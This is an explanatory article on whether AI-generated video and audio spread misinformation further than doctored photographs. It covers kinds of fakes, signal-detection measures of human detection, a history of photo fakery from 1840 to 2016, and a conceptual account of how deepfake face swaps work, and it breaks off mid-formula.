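# Synthetic Media and Misinformation: Whether Fake Video and Audio Spread Further Than Doctored Photographs

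## Kinds of fake media, and how spotting them is measured

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings and videos produced wholly or largely by a machine-learning model. They concern researchers who study misinformation (false or misleading material that circulates as true) because people have long treated recordings as evidence that something happened. But people have also faked photographs since the 1840s, first in the darkroom and later with editing software, and viewers are poor at spotting the fakes. The question is therefore why fake video and speech might be worse than doctored photographs.

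There are obvious reasons to expect trouble from fake video and audio. A video of someone talking gives viewers a voice and a manner to recognise as well as the face they would see in a still picture. Faking speech once took an impersonator and faking an event took a film crew, but either can now be done with a typed sentence. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, however, Britt Paris and Joan Donovan of the research institute Data & Society argued that deepfakes were no new threat to democracy and that successful deception has never needed advanced technology. They were writing before anyone could generate a realistic video from a sentence. Judging between these positions requires terms for the kinds of fakes and for the ways researchers test people on them.

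### The kinds of fake

The easiest kind of fake to make is miscaptioned media, which are genuine, unaltered images or footage presented as showing something else, such as a video of an old flood posted as this morning's. In *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact-checked claims that involved images or other media, simple tricks with context were still the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. Miscaptioning remains common on X. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted more than 150,000 pairs of posts and corrections from the platform and classed 60 percent of the image entries and 76 percent of the video entries as miscaptioned.

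A doctored photograph is a real photograph that someone altered after it was taken, for instance by copying part of a crowd to fill an empty square. Chrysidis and colleagues class such pictures as "edited", a category that also covers altered video. A cheapfake is real footage made misleading by simple editing, without machine learning. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry gives the best-known example, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that was slowed down to make her seem drunk. Paris and Donovan, who coined the term, also applied it to lookalikes, photoshopped pictures and relabelled footage.

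A deepfake is a recording in which a machine-learning model has given one person the face, lips or voice of another. A face swap might put a senator's face on an actor's body, while a lip-sync keeps the speaker's own face and redraws the mouth to match new audio. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a face swap can work from a single image of the target, while a lip-sync needs minutes of video of that person.

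A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The faker can type a script for a model to read in that voice, or record an actor and have a model convert the recording to that voice while keeping the words and timing. The European Commission (2026) gives the example of a newspaper podcast whose regular presenters discuss the news in cloned voices. A generated video is a clip in which a model creates the whole scene from a written prompt or a single still image. One example is a scene of a collapsing glacier made by typing a sentence into Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

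The term "deep fake" is used more loosely outside this scheme, and its legal meaning is much broader. The European Union's AI Act covers images, sound and video of persons, objects, places, entities or events. Under the Commission's guidelines, a deep fake must closely resemble its subject, the subject must exist or plausibly be able to exist, and the result must falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. The maker need not intend to deceive. A realistic generated image of a flood in a real city would probably count, even though it contains no one's face or voice. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not, because such a thing could not plausibly exist.

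These labels describe how someone made an item, not whether it misleads. Correcting the colours of a news photograph alters it but usually deceives nobody. A false caption leaves the photograph unchanged, but a philosopher discussed in *Untangling Photographic Manipulation* (2024) has pointed out that a caption can be enough to give viewers a false belief about the scene.

### From making to correcting

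A fake passes through up to five stages. Someone makes it. People see it, usually because a platform's feed or another user has shown it to them. Some viewers believe it. Some share it with new viewers, whether or not they believe it. Someone may correct it with a fact-check or a note under the post, often after most of the audience has moved on.

A new technology can change one of these stages without changing the others. Suppose 1,000 fakes circulate in a month, each reaches 100 viewers, and 20 percent of viewers believe what they see, which makes 20,000 mistaken viewings. If a generator then cuts the cost of production and the number of fakes rises to 10,000, but people spend no more time on their feeds and fakes take up no more of that time, the average fake reaches 10 viewers and the total is still 20,000. If instead the number of fakes stays at 1,000 but they become more convincing,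 so that 30 percent of viewers believe them, the total rises to 30,000 with no extra views. Researchers can therefore learn little about how many people are fooled by counting fakes, or about reach by testing how many people are fooled.

Real fakes can also be harder to correct at one stage and easier at another. Chrysidis and colleagues collected data from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections and the platform shows those that raters who usually disagree find helpful. AI-generated posts were over-represented among the posts with the most engagement. AI-generated videos also took longer to get a first note, with a median of 11.3 hours against 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. But once somebody had written a note, raters were more likely to agree on it, reaching agreement for 36 percent of the AI-generated videos and about 30 percent of the others. The data include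 only posts that at least one user flagged, so they may miss the most convincing fakes.

Believing a video can also mean two things, that the recording is genuine or that what it conveys is true. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing*, measured the two separately. They showed American adults a short lecture on viruses, in some versions with a synthetic face or voice, and asked whether the video had been digitally altered. They also asked how accurate, authentic and believable the message was. A viewer could reasonably answer that the voice was fake but the information about viruses was accurate.

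People can share something without holding either sort of belief. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people judged it but little effect on whether they intended to share it. They attribute this mostly to inattention, since people who could have told that a headline was false did not stop to consider whether it was. Only about 16 percent of the false headlines shared were shared by people who knew they were false. Some deliberate sharing is harmless or even useful, since people also share false material to discuss or correct it, as *An ontological analysis of misinformation in online social networks* (2021) notes. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share*, point out that viewers may also knowingly share an AI-generated video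 because it is entertaining.

Belief makes sharing more likely. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), participants were more likely to share a claim the more accurate they thought it was, and their most common reason for not sharing one was that they doubted it. But the number of shares is a poor measure of how many people believe a claim.

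### Hits, false alarms and bias

In most detection experiments, people see a mixture of real and fake items and judge which are which. Researchers summarise the answers with the hit rate, which is the share of fakes called fake, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real items called fake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), for example, participants caught 282 deepfakes and missed 108, a hit rate of 72 percent. They accepted 308 real videos and mistook 82 for fakes, a false-alarm rate of 21 percent.

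Neither number means much by itself, because anyone can raise their hit rate by saying "fake" more often. A readiness to give one answer rather than the other, whatever the item, is called bias. To separate it from ability, researchers borrow a method from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. The theory supposes that each item strikes the viewer as more or less suspicious. Real items scatter around one level of suspicion in a bell curve, and fakes scatter around a higher level in a second bell curve of the same width. The viewer sets a cutoff somewhere and calls everything above it fake. Moving the cutoff changes the bias. The distance between the two curves, which the cutoff does not affect, is the viewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

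d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the curve's width) above or below the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about +1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. Equal gains in percentage count for more near the extremes. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.25, while going from 89 to 99 percent adds 1.10, which fits the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to remove.

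A hypothetical viewer who catches 70 percent of fakes and wrongly rejects 30 percent of real items has a d′ of about 1.05, since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52. A second hypothetical viewer calls 90 percent of everything fake without looking. This viewer catches 90 percent of the fakes but also rejects 90 percent of the real items, so the two z values are the same and d′ is 0.

In a third, intermediate case, the first viewer reads an alarming article about deepfakes and becomes more suspicious, lowering the cutoff until the hit rate reaches 90 percent. If the viewer is no better at telling fake from real, d′ stays at 1.05 and the false-alarm rate must rise to 59 percent. The table also gives overall accuracy on a test that is half fakes, and c, the usual measure of bias. A negative c means a lean towards "fake" and a positive one a lean towards "real".

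| Invented viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Same eye, more suspicious | 90% | 59% | 65% | 1.05 | −0.76 |
| Calls 90% of everything fake | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | −1.28 |

Accuracy depends on the share of fakes in the test as well as on the viewer. If nine out of ten items were fake, the viewer who is not looking would score 82 percent, and the even-handed viewer would still score 70 percent.

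The same pattern appears in real experiments. Pasternak and colleagues had 80 people judge 30 clips each, half of them real. Hearing participants and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants caught similar shares of the deepfakes, 87 and 83 percent. But hearing participants wrongly called 11 percent of the real clips fake, while deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did so for 30 percent, which gives a d′ of 2.35 against 1.47. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants also leaned towards answering "fake" (c of −0.20), and hearing participants had practically no lean.

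Leaving out the accuracy rate for either real or fake videos can reverse a conclusion. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers identified only 64 percent of real videos correctly, which the researchers interpreted as a bias towards doubting authentic footage. Xue and colleagues, citing the same experiment, put its overall accuracy at about 60 percent. If so, viewers must have identified fewer than 64 percent of the fakes, and any bias was towards judging videos real. The 36 percent false-alarm rate is better explained by low sensitivity than by suspicion.

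Published figures are also hard to compare. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies but did not pool the results because the designs and measures differed so much. Some researchers asked viewers whether the media was real or fake, others asked for a rating from one to seven, and others asked only whether viewers had noticed anything odd. Average accuracy ranged from 58 to 75 percent when researchers asked directly. When they asked indirectly, without warning viewers that fakes were present, detection ranged from 0 to 84 percent. Papers can also use the same term differently. A "false positive rate" usually means the share of genuine items judged fake, but in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) the rate of 27 percent is the share of fakes that viewers accepted as genuine, which corresponds to a hit rate of 73 percent.

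Even a carefully measured d′ does not show how often a viewer's flags would be right in an ordinary feed, because laboratory tests are usually about half fakes and an ordinary feed probably is not. If the even-handed viewer saw 1,000 clips, 10 of them fake, they would correctly flag 7 fakes and wrongly flag 297 genuine clips, so only about one flag in 43 would be right.

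## Doctored photographs, 1840 to 2016

Researchers did few tests of how people respond to doctored photographs before the 2010s, so the best evidence for most of photography's history is the fakes themselves. The important facts about each fake are its cost, who could make it, how it reached people and how someone discovered it was fake.

### The darkroom

The earliest known fake photograph was unaltered. In October 1840 Hippolyte Bayard, a Paris civil servant who had invented a photographic process, posed slumped under a sheet with his eyes closed. *The 19th-Century Selfie Pioneer* (Migdol, 2024) describes three versions of the picture. On the back of the last one Bayard wrote that it showed the corpse of an inventor who had drowned himself because the government had given so much to his rival Louis Daguerre and nothing to him. Bayard lived until 1887. Any deception lies in the pose and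 the note. Making the picture mainly took patience, since early exposures lasted from 20 minutes to three hours, but very few people in 1840 could have taken a photograph of any kind.

Photographers soon began altering pictures, largely because their equipment was so poor. Early plates recorded land and sky unevenly and left the sky blotchy. Gustave Le Gray and others worked around this by printing two negatives on one sheet, one exposed for the land and the other for the sky, according to *First Major Exhibition Devoted to History of Manipulated Photography Before Digital Age*, the Metropolitan Museum of Art's press release for a 2012 show. In 1857 George Washington Wilson cut out separate portraits of society figures, assembled them into a crowd and photographed the collage. His gallerist then had to answer questions about when and where all these people had met, according to Smithsonian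 magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future*. Portrait studios hired women to retouch portraits by softening wrinkles and reshaping noses.

It is hard to know how many viewers would have called any of this faking. Peter Manseau, a curator at the National Museum of American History, told Smithsonian magazine that at the time there was "no understanding that an image should be objective". In 1869, the photographer Henry Peach Robinson similarly argued that a photograph need not be "an actual, literal, and absolute fact" so long as it represented truth (quoted in DJangi, 2024, *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes*).

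But some people expected a photograph to be a plain record. William Fox Talbot, who invented another early process, called photography "the pencil of nature" in 1844 (Habgood-Coote, 2023, *What the deep history of deepfakes tells us about trust in images*). Photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep retouched prints out of their exhibitions. The art historian Michael Leja thinks that New Yorkers who saw photographs of the Civil War dead simply took them as truth. Expectations probably varied with the kind of picture, so a customer who paid to have their nose made smaller in a portrait could still treat a battlefield photograph as evidence.

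The most famous political fake of the 1860s, a portrait with Abraham Lincoln's head on the body of the pro-slavery politician John C. Calhoun, is an engraving, not a photograph. According to Mississippi State University's catalogue, the printmaker William Pate combined an 1852 engraving of Calhoun by Alexander Ritchie with Anthony Berger's 1864 photograph of Lincoln. Pate also changed the wording on the papers beside the figure, so that "strict constitution" became "constitution" and "free trade" became "union". The historian Harold Holzer, cited in Digital Camera World's *Abraham Lincoln vs John Calhoun*, thinks Pate was meeting the demand for heroic portraits after Lincoln's assassination in April 1865. The Bronx Documentary Center says somebody mistook the hand-drawn engraving for a photograph in the 1980s, and DJangi was still calling it a photo in 2024.

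Photographers helped make the pictures that showed Jefferson Davis, the president of the defeated Confederacy, in petticoats. Union cavalry captured Davis in Georgia on 10 May 1865. He had grabbed his wife's overcoat in the rush to escape, according to the International Center of Photography's *President in Petticoats!*, and the story grew from that. The first official report did not mention his clothes. A second dispatch two days later, reproduced in the Center's *Mrs. Jeff. Davis*, described him running for the woods in one of his wife's dresses until his boots gave him away. Newspapers printed it, and studios put Davis's photographed head on drawn or photographed bodies in bonnets and hoop skirts, with the boots showing. They sold the results on cards about the size of a modern playing card, and rivals pirated the best ones.

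The body on such a card was plainly a drawing, but a buyer who saw that might still believe that Davis had fled in a dress. The false claim had come from an army report, and the pictures made it funny and easy to pass around. In 1869 Davis sat for a photograph in the clothes he had worn at his capture, as Mental Floss recounts, but it did little to stop the story.

### The case against Mumler

William Mumler, a Boston jewellery engraver, made one of the Davis cards, but he mainly sold ghost portraits. In 1862 he developed a self-portrait and found a faint young woman beside him, probably because he had reused a glass plate without cleaning it properly. Strochlic (2025) describes what followed in *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*. During and after the Civil War, bereaved families paid Mumler $10 a sitting, more than $300 in today's money, for portraits in which a dead relative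 appeared behind them. The scheme began to fail in Boston when a client recognised one of the spirits as his wife, who was alive. Mumler moved to New York, where the *World* newspaper brought a fraud complaint against him in 1869.

The American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery* describes the proceedings as a preliminary hearing with seven days of testimony and argument, though later writers usually call them a trial. The most useful account is *New York Correspondence* by Charles Hull, a photographer who reported the hearing for a trade journal that year and was furious about it. Hull writes that two photographers, Oscar Mason and Abraham Bogardus, made ghost pictures for sitters whom they had warned to expect a trick. The sitters, including the showman P. T. Barnum and another who understood photography, watched everything from the cleaning of the glass to the development of the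 negative, and none of them saw how it was done. In one method, Mason copied a figure onto a transparent sliver of mica, mounted it on a pin at the end of a stick and slipped it inside the camera while focusing.

Hull also checked one of Mumler's prints for physical mistakes. The ghost's face was shadowed on the opposite side from the sitter's. Her hand held a bouquet in front of him while her upper arm hung straight down at her side, which is impossible for someone reaching around him from behind. Hull concluded that Mumler had copied her from an old picture.

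Police Justice Dowling told the court that he was "morally convinced" of trickery, but he discharged Mumler because the prosecution had not shown how Mumler did it. The photographers had shown only that the pictures could be fakes. Hull complained that Dowling had made it impossible to show Mumler's method by refusing to order the apparatus seized when the complaint came in.

The *World* responded with a column asking who could now trust a photograph, when people had believed that, "like figures, they could not lie". The newspaper had just lost its case and had good reason to sound alarmed, but the column shows that at least some readers in 1869 believed photographs were truthful. Some photographers later felt that the hearing had hurt their trade more than Mumler had, because it taught the public how easily a photograph could deceive.

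Exposing a fake did not always change believers' minds. In Paris in 1875, another spirit photographer, Edouard Buguet, confessed in court, demonstrated his methods and went to prison for a year, but his followers still insisted that the pictures were real.

### How long a fake could last

A more elaborate political fake followed the defeat of the Paris Commune, the radical government that held the city for two months in 1871. The portrait photographer Eugène Appert set out to show its atrocities, which nobody had photographed. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes how he photographed the streets and actors in suitable poses, replaced the actors' heads with those of Commune members, pasted the figures onto the street scenes and painted over the joins. He captioned the prints with dates and names, and they sold widely, including as postcards. It is unclear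 how many buyers thought they were genuine. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged scenes.

Appert needed a studio, hired actors and considerable skill. By 1917, two girls in the English village of Cottingley could fake photographs of fairies well enough to convince Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, who published them in a magazine. Many people laughed at him, and a 1922 headline called him "Hopelessly Crazy". By then the public knew more about trick photography, but people believed other fakes for decades.

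| Picture | How it was faked | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Grant on horseback among his troops, about 1902 | Grant's head on another officer's body, in front of Confederate prisoners | In 2007 a Library of Congress assistant thought it looked odd while refiling it | About 105 years |
| Air combat in the First World War, published 1933 | A former pilot who built film props photographed model planes | Smithsonian archivists worked it out in 1984 | 51 years |
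| The Loch Ness Monster, 1934 | A group of friends set a toy adrift | A son of one of them confessed in 1975 | 41 years |
| The "Brown Lady" ghost of Raynham Hall, 1936 | Two photographs combined | Revealed as a composite in 1984 | 48 years |

These famous cases overstate how long a typical fake lasted, because people forget a picture that somebody debunks within a week. They also leave out any fake that nobody has caught. Ordinary viewers did little of the detecting in these cases. Thousands of people must have looked at the Grant picture before a staff member at the library that held it became suspicious. The library could then trace the parts because it also held the 1864 portrait used for the head and the photograph of another general used for the horse and body.

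### Staged film

Film-makers were faking war footage within a few years of the invention of cinema because they could not film real combat. The Library of Congress essay *The Motion Picture Camera Goes to War* follows the cameramen whom American companies sent to the Spanish-American War of 1898. Paley, who worked for Thomas Edison's company, spent a night in the rain after his cart broke down and went home sick with a broken camera. A cameraman for the rival Biograph company caught typhoid malaria. The equipment could not capture a battle anyway, so Edison offered re-enactments, which were much cheaper than real footage. Habgood-Coote mentions staged cavalry charges and naval battles fought with toy boats.

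A better-documented example is *The Battle of the Somme*, a British film of more than an hour that opened in 34 London cinemas on 21 August 1916, while the battle was still going on. Most of it is real. But one of its two cameramen, Geoffrey Malins, had filmed the attack only from a distance, and the other's footage of it was apparently unusable. Malins seems to have gone back to France to recreate the attack at a British trench-mortar school behind the lines, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. Audiences found the recreated close-ups, though brief, especially shocking because they seemed to show British soldiers being killed.

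The Western Front Association's *The Somme Film* explains how the staging was discovered. The men going over the top are carrying too little equipment, and in a 1978 book the film historian Kevin Brownlow identified someone who had seen Malins filming at the school. Both clues concern the event in front of the camera, because the film itself had no joins or brushstrokes to find. Toy boats might pass for a fleet in 1898, but a convincing infantry attack took real soldiers in uniform, and therefore the army's cooperation.

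### How altering news pictures became an offence

Until the 1880s most newspapers could not print photographs. They printed engravings that artists copied from photographs by hand, often with embellishments. Half-tone printing, which turns a photograph into a pattern of tiny dots that a press can reproduce, made the copying unnecessary, but the people who prepared the pictures kept altering them. Stephen Horgan wrote in a photographic journal in 1884 that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine said, "Everybody 'fakes'." In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking".

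The philosopher Habgood-Coote, who uses this history to question how new the problem of deepfakes is, draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain what changed. In the 1880s reporters also invented details to add colour to their stories, and "fake" was a neutral name for this. By the late 1890s journalists were presenting themselves as professionals who dealt in facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers then did the same, promoting the camera as an impartial machine and themselves as committed to the truth, and calling anyone who altered a picture a faker. Photographers who wanted newspapers to trust them had a reason to follow the rule against altering pictures and to denounce those who broke it, and the change involved no new technology.

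The rule spread slowly, and not everyone adopted it. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed what it called composographs, staged or pasted-up pictures of news events, many of them sexual. Another publication showed a zeppelin docking at the top of the Empire State Building, which never happened. By Habgood-Coote's account, manipulation became less common in the press after the 1930s but persisted in art, satire and propaganda.

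Doctoring also persisted where the state ran the press. In the Soviet Union under Stalin, the historian Jessica Werneke told DJangi, the art departments of official newspapers and journals did most of it. Much of the work was cosmetic, such as airbrushing out Stalin's smallpox scars, but the same departments also removed people. A picture printed in 1937 shows Stalin with three colleagues, including Nikolai Yezhov, then head of the secret police. Yezhov lost his post, was arrested, and was executed in 1940. When the picture next appeared in print, he was missing from it.

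This cost the state very little, since it already employed the artists and owned the presses. Anyone who had kept the 1937 printing could have spotted the change, but would have had nowhere to publish it. In New York, a rival newspaper could embarrass an editor who printed a fake, but Soviet editors made the fakes themselves and had no rival newspapers to expose them.

### Editing software

Digital editing was causing alarm five years before Adobe released Photoshop. In 1985 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". Mia Fineman, who curated the Metropolitan Museum's 2012 show, has pointed out that many of Photoshop's tools reproduce darkroom techniques. She also told PBS that fake decapitation was "the LOLcats of the 19th century", meaning that trick photographs were an ordinary joke. Retouching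 had required a darkroom, steady hands and years of practice, but software let an amateur with a home computer copy a patch of sky over an unwanted figure and undo the change if it looked wrong.

*Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (Schetinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) describes the case of Dimitri De Angelis, an Australian who posed as a successful music producer. To impress investors, he sent them digitally forged photographs of himself beside Pope John Paul II, Bill Clinton and Bill Gates. He took more than $7 million from ten people over five years, and in March 2013 a court sentenced him to twelve years in prison. The pictures only had to fool those ten people, who had no particular reason to check them, rather than the public or a picture editor.

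Knowledgeable people recognized another forgery as soon as they saw it. In May 2016 Dinesh and Tarakeshwari Rathod, who were celebrating as the first Indian couple to climb Everest, produced summit photographs time-stamped 6.25 a.m. Fellow climbers said that the couple had never reached the top, and the shadows looked more like those of midday. The Nepalese government investigated, concluded that the photographs were fake and banned the couple from climbing in Nepal for ten years. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) use the case in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* to show how helpful shadows can be. But the accusation came from other climbers, and the shadows were evidence of forgery only because the photographs had a time stamp.

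In 2015 World Press Photo, one of the most prestigious contests in photojournalism, disqualified 22 entrants for manipulating their pictures, including an overall prize winner. The organisers wrote a new code of ethics requiring pictures to represent the scene accurately and fairly. They also introduced a computerised check for every entry that reached the penultimate round, evidently because they did not trust a panel of experts to spot alterations by eye.

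A survey of photojournalists around the same time suggests why the rule was hard to police. About three-quarters regarded manipulation as a serious problem. Half said they always or often enhanced their files, which includes ordinary adjustments of brightness and colour and is not necessarily deceptive. A quarter admitted altering the content of a photograph at least sometimes. Nobody knows how large those alterations were, but a quarter is high for a profession that had used "faker" as an insult for a century.

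By then, most pictures never reached a professional. By one estimate, people were uploading more than 350 million photographs a day to Facebook, with nobody but other users to check them.

### What viewers could see

In the mid-2010s researchers began to measure how well viewers could spot doctored photographs. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) ran two online experiments with unpaid volunteers. For the first, Sophie Nightingale took ten photographs of people in everyday settings from the internet and doctored six of them in five ways: airbrushing faces, adding or removing objects, distorting the geometry (by skewing the top of a bridge, for example), changing shadows so that they no longer matched the light, and combining all four changes.

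The 707 participants each saw ten photographs of different scenes, five of them doctored, and had no time limit. For each photograph, they said whether it had been digitally altered. If they said yes, they chose the box on a three-by-three grid where they thought the change was.

Participants classified 66 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 72 percent of the originals and caught 60 percent of the doctored ones. Their d′ was 0.80, so they could tell the two apart, but less well than the even-handed viewer in the invented example above, whose d′ was 1.05. They leaned slightly towards calling pictures real (c = 0.16). They located only 45 percent of the alterations, compared with the 24 percent expected from random clicking.

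Photographs from the internet may already have been edited, so Nightingale took her own for the second experiment. This time all 659 participants had to point to the most likely place for an alteration, even if they thought the picture was genuine. Accuracy dropped to 62 percent and d′ to 0.56, but the share of doctored pictures that people caught rose from 60 to 65 percent. Participants were more suspicious of pictures in general, so they also accepted only 58 percent of the originals as genuine. The slight bias towards "real" in the first experiment became an even slighter bias towards "fake" (c of −0.07).

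Nightingale and colleagues suggest that having to search every picture may have made people look more carefully, and note that people spent an average of 14 seconds longer on each one. A few very long times can raise an average, though, and the median time fell from 30 seconds to 24. Having to look for faults may just have made people suspicious. The two experiments also used different photographs, which could account for some of the drop in sensitivity.

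How much an alteration changed the picture best predicted whether people noticed it. In the second experiment, the correlation between the average change in colour and brightness and the share of people who caught the fake was 0.80. In the first it was only 0.34, possibly because file compression had distorted the measurement. Physical impossibility mattered less than the researchers had expected. In the first experiment people did better on altered shadows and skewed buildings than on whitened teeth and missing objects, but in the second they were best at noticing added or missing objects. Airbrushing was the hardest to catch and locate. An interest in photography helped a little in the second experiment but not in the first.

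Schetinger and colleagues had set a harder test two years earlier. They collected 17,208 answers from nearly 400 people about 177 images, 97 of them fakes from databases that forensic researchers use. Participants who called an image fake had to click on the evidence, and their answer counted only if they clicked on or near the alteration. By that standard, people were right 58 percent of the time and caught 46.5 percent of the fakes.

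Schetinger's headline figure of 58 percent is therefore not comparable with Nightingale's 66 percent. On the yes-or-no answers alone, without the clicks, Schetinger's participants were right 66.3 percent of the time. By the published counts, they called 63 percent of the fakes and 29 percent of the originals fake, which gives a d′ of about 0.87. The results also match on the stricter standard, which requires people to recognise a fake and locate the alteration. In Nightingale's second experiment, people located 56 percent of the alterations, but for 10 percent of the doctored pictures they did so after saying that the picture was genuine. That leaves about 46 percent that met both requirements, almost exactly Schetinger's figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different pictures and volunteers.

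Schetinger's participants were worst at noticing when an object had been removed. They caught about 39 percent of the images with an object erased, 47 percent of those with one part copied to another, and 59 percent of those with material added from another photograph. Only 20 of the images involved erasing, so this ranking is tentative. But it suggests that removing a person from a group, as Soviet retouchers usually did, was among the hardest kinds of fakery to detect.

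Telling people where to look did not help much. In the first of the 2019 experiments on shadows, Nightingale and her co-authors showed 102 people computer-generated street scenes, highlighted one lamppost in each and asked whether its shadow was consistent with the others. This can be checked with a ruler, because lines drawn from the tips of the shadows through the tops of the objects must all meet at the light source. Participants were right 61 percent of the time and noticed 46 percent of the wrong shadows, giving a sensitivity (d′) of 0.41. Hull's method of checking which side a ghost's shadow fell on works, but most people don't use it or use it badly.

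Like most laboratory results, these probably overstate how many fakes people notice in an ordinary feed. Nightingale deliberately included shadow and geometry errors that a careful forger would avoid, though her participants had no caption or source to help them.

### Checks other than the eye

People seem to judge photographs by their captions and sources. The 2019 paper describes a study by Kasra, Shen and O'Brien in which participants judged pictures that came with news stories. They did poorly, and they explained their answers by referring to the credibility of the platform or details in the accompanying text, rarely to lighting or shadows. This is a reasonable approach, given how little most people can tell from the pixels, but it makes them dependent on the publisher and on the caption being honest.

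For much of the twentieth century, the publisher of a photograph was often a newspaper, where a picture editor chose what to print. The editor may not have been much better than readers at spotting a fake, but could refuse to buy from a photographer who had been caught once. A freelance who lost the trust of the big newspapers could no longer make a living. Entrants to World Press Photo faced the same threat, but it does not deter somebody who posts a single picture from an anonymous account.

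Another method was to check a photograph against its original. A negative is hard to alter and easy to compare with a print, and the unprocessed file from a digital camera can serve the same purpose. For old pictures, Micah Messenheimer, a curator at the Library of Congress, told DJangi that the history of ownership is the key to authenticating them. Conservators can also test the paper and chemicals. By 2015, forensic software was better than people at detecting at least certain kinds of fake. Schetinger and colleagues cite a program for spliced images that caught 68 percent of the fakes and accepted 90 percent of the originals. These methods take time, and many require access to things the forger does not want to hand over. Dowling would not let the prosecution seize Mumler's equipment, and prosecutors could not prove their case without it.

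Film was a different kind of check, because hardly anyone could fake it. Doctoring a photograph means changing one image, but a minute of film at 24 frames a second contains 1,440, and an altered face has to keep the right shape, lighting and expression in every one and match the voice. Film studios could do this, and trick films go back at least to 1900, when Georges Méliès used repeated exposures to play all seven members of an orchestra. But such effects were "wildly expensive", according to Smithsonian magazine. In 2016 an amateur could put a politician into a compromising photograph in an afternoon, but making the matching video would have taken a visual-effects team or an actor who looked and sounded like the politician.

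## Face swaps and slowed-down clips, 2017 to 2022

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos that showed the faces of famous actresses on other women's bodies. A program did most of the work, so the user did not need a visual-effects team. Face-swapping software already existed. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, date the first more automated systems to between 2004 and 2008, and later ones warped photographs or fitted three-dimensional models of heads. The Reddit user's program instead learned to draw each face from thousands of examples.

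### How the face swap worked

The program relied on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. One network, the encoder, turns a picture of a face into a short list of numbers called the code. Another, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. During training, the software compares the rebuilt picture with the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference. The code holds far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, so the encoder has to summarise the picture instead of copying it.

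A face swap takes one encoder and two decoders. Suppose a faker wants to put a celebrity's face on the performer in an existing video. The encoder E trains on pictures of both people. One decoder, D₁, trains only on the performer, and the other, D₂, only on the celebrity:

D₁(E(performer)) ≈ performer

D₂(E(celebrity)) ≈ celebrity

After training, the faker takes each frame of the video and sends the performer's face through the celebrity's decoder:

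D₂(E(performer)) = celebrity's face with the performer's expression

This works because both decoders build faces from codes that the same encoder produces. According to *Celeb-DF* (2019), the shared encoder is meant to capture what does not depend on identity, such as facial expression, while each decoder supplies one person's features. If the performer smiles with her head turned to the left, the code represents something like "smiling, turned left". The celebrity's decoder was trained only on the celebrity's face, so it produces that face smiling and turned left. The separation is imperfect, and some of the performer's features can appear in the result.

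Face-swapping software doesn't need pictures of the two people with the same expression, but it does have to prepare the pictures it uses. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe in *DeepFaceLab* how their popular open-source program does this. The program finds the face in every frame, locates landmarks on it, and turns and scales it to a standard position. It can also mask out hair, fingers or glasses that cover part of the face. After training, it moves each generated face back to the original position and angle, matches the skin tone, blends the edges and sharpens the result.

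A face swap changes only the face and keeps the rest of the performer, such as the hair, body and voice. This didn't matter to the Reddit user, but a faker who wanted to show a politician confessing to something also needed a passable lookalike and someone to imitate the voice.

### Lip-syncing and adversarial training

Lip-syncing removes the need for a lookalike, because the faker starts with real footage of the politician and changes only the mouth. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington did this to Barack Obama. According to Mirsky and Lee, a network first converted a sound recording into a sequence of mouth shapes. The software then searched for frames in which Obama's mouth had a similar shape, combined them into a new mouth and copied in sharper teeth from other frames. It then re-timed the footage to suit the new speech and blended in the mouth. The researchers used 17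 hours of video of Obama. By 2019 another team needed only two or three minutes of video of its subject.

Early generated faces tended to look blurred. When a network is trained to minimise its average error and the exact position of a wrinkle cannot be predicted, smooth skin gives the lowest error. Petrov and colleagues complained that the faces from almost all systems at the time lacked moles and wrinkles.

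Adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, gives the network that draws the pictures (the generator) an opponent. The opponent, the discriminator, looks at a picture and estimates the probability D that it is real. For a real picture x and a generated picture g, the training score is:

log D(x) + log(1 − D(g))

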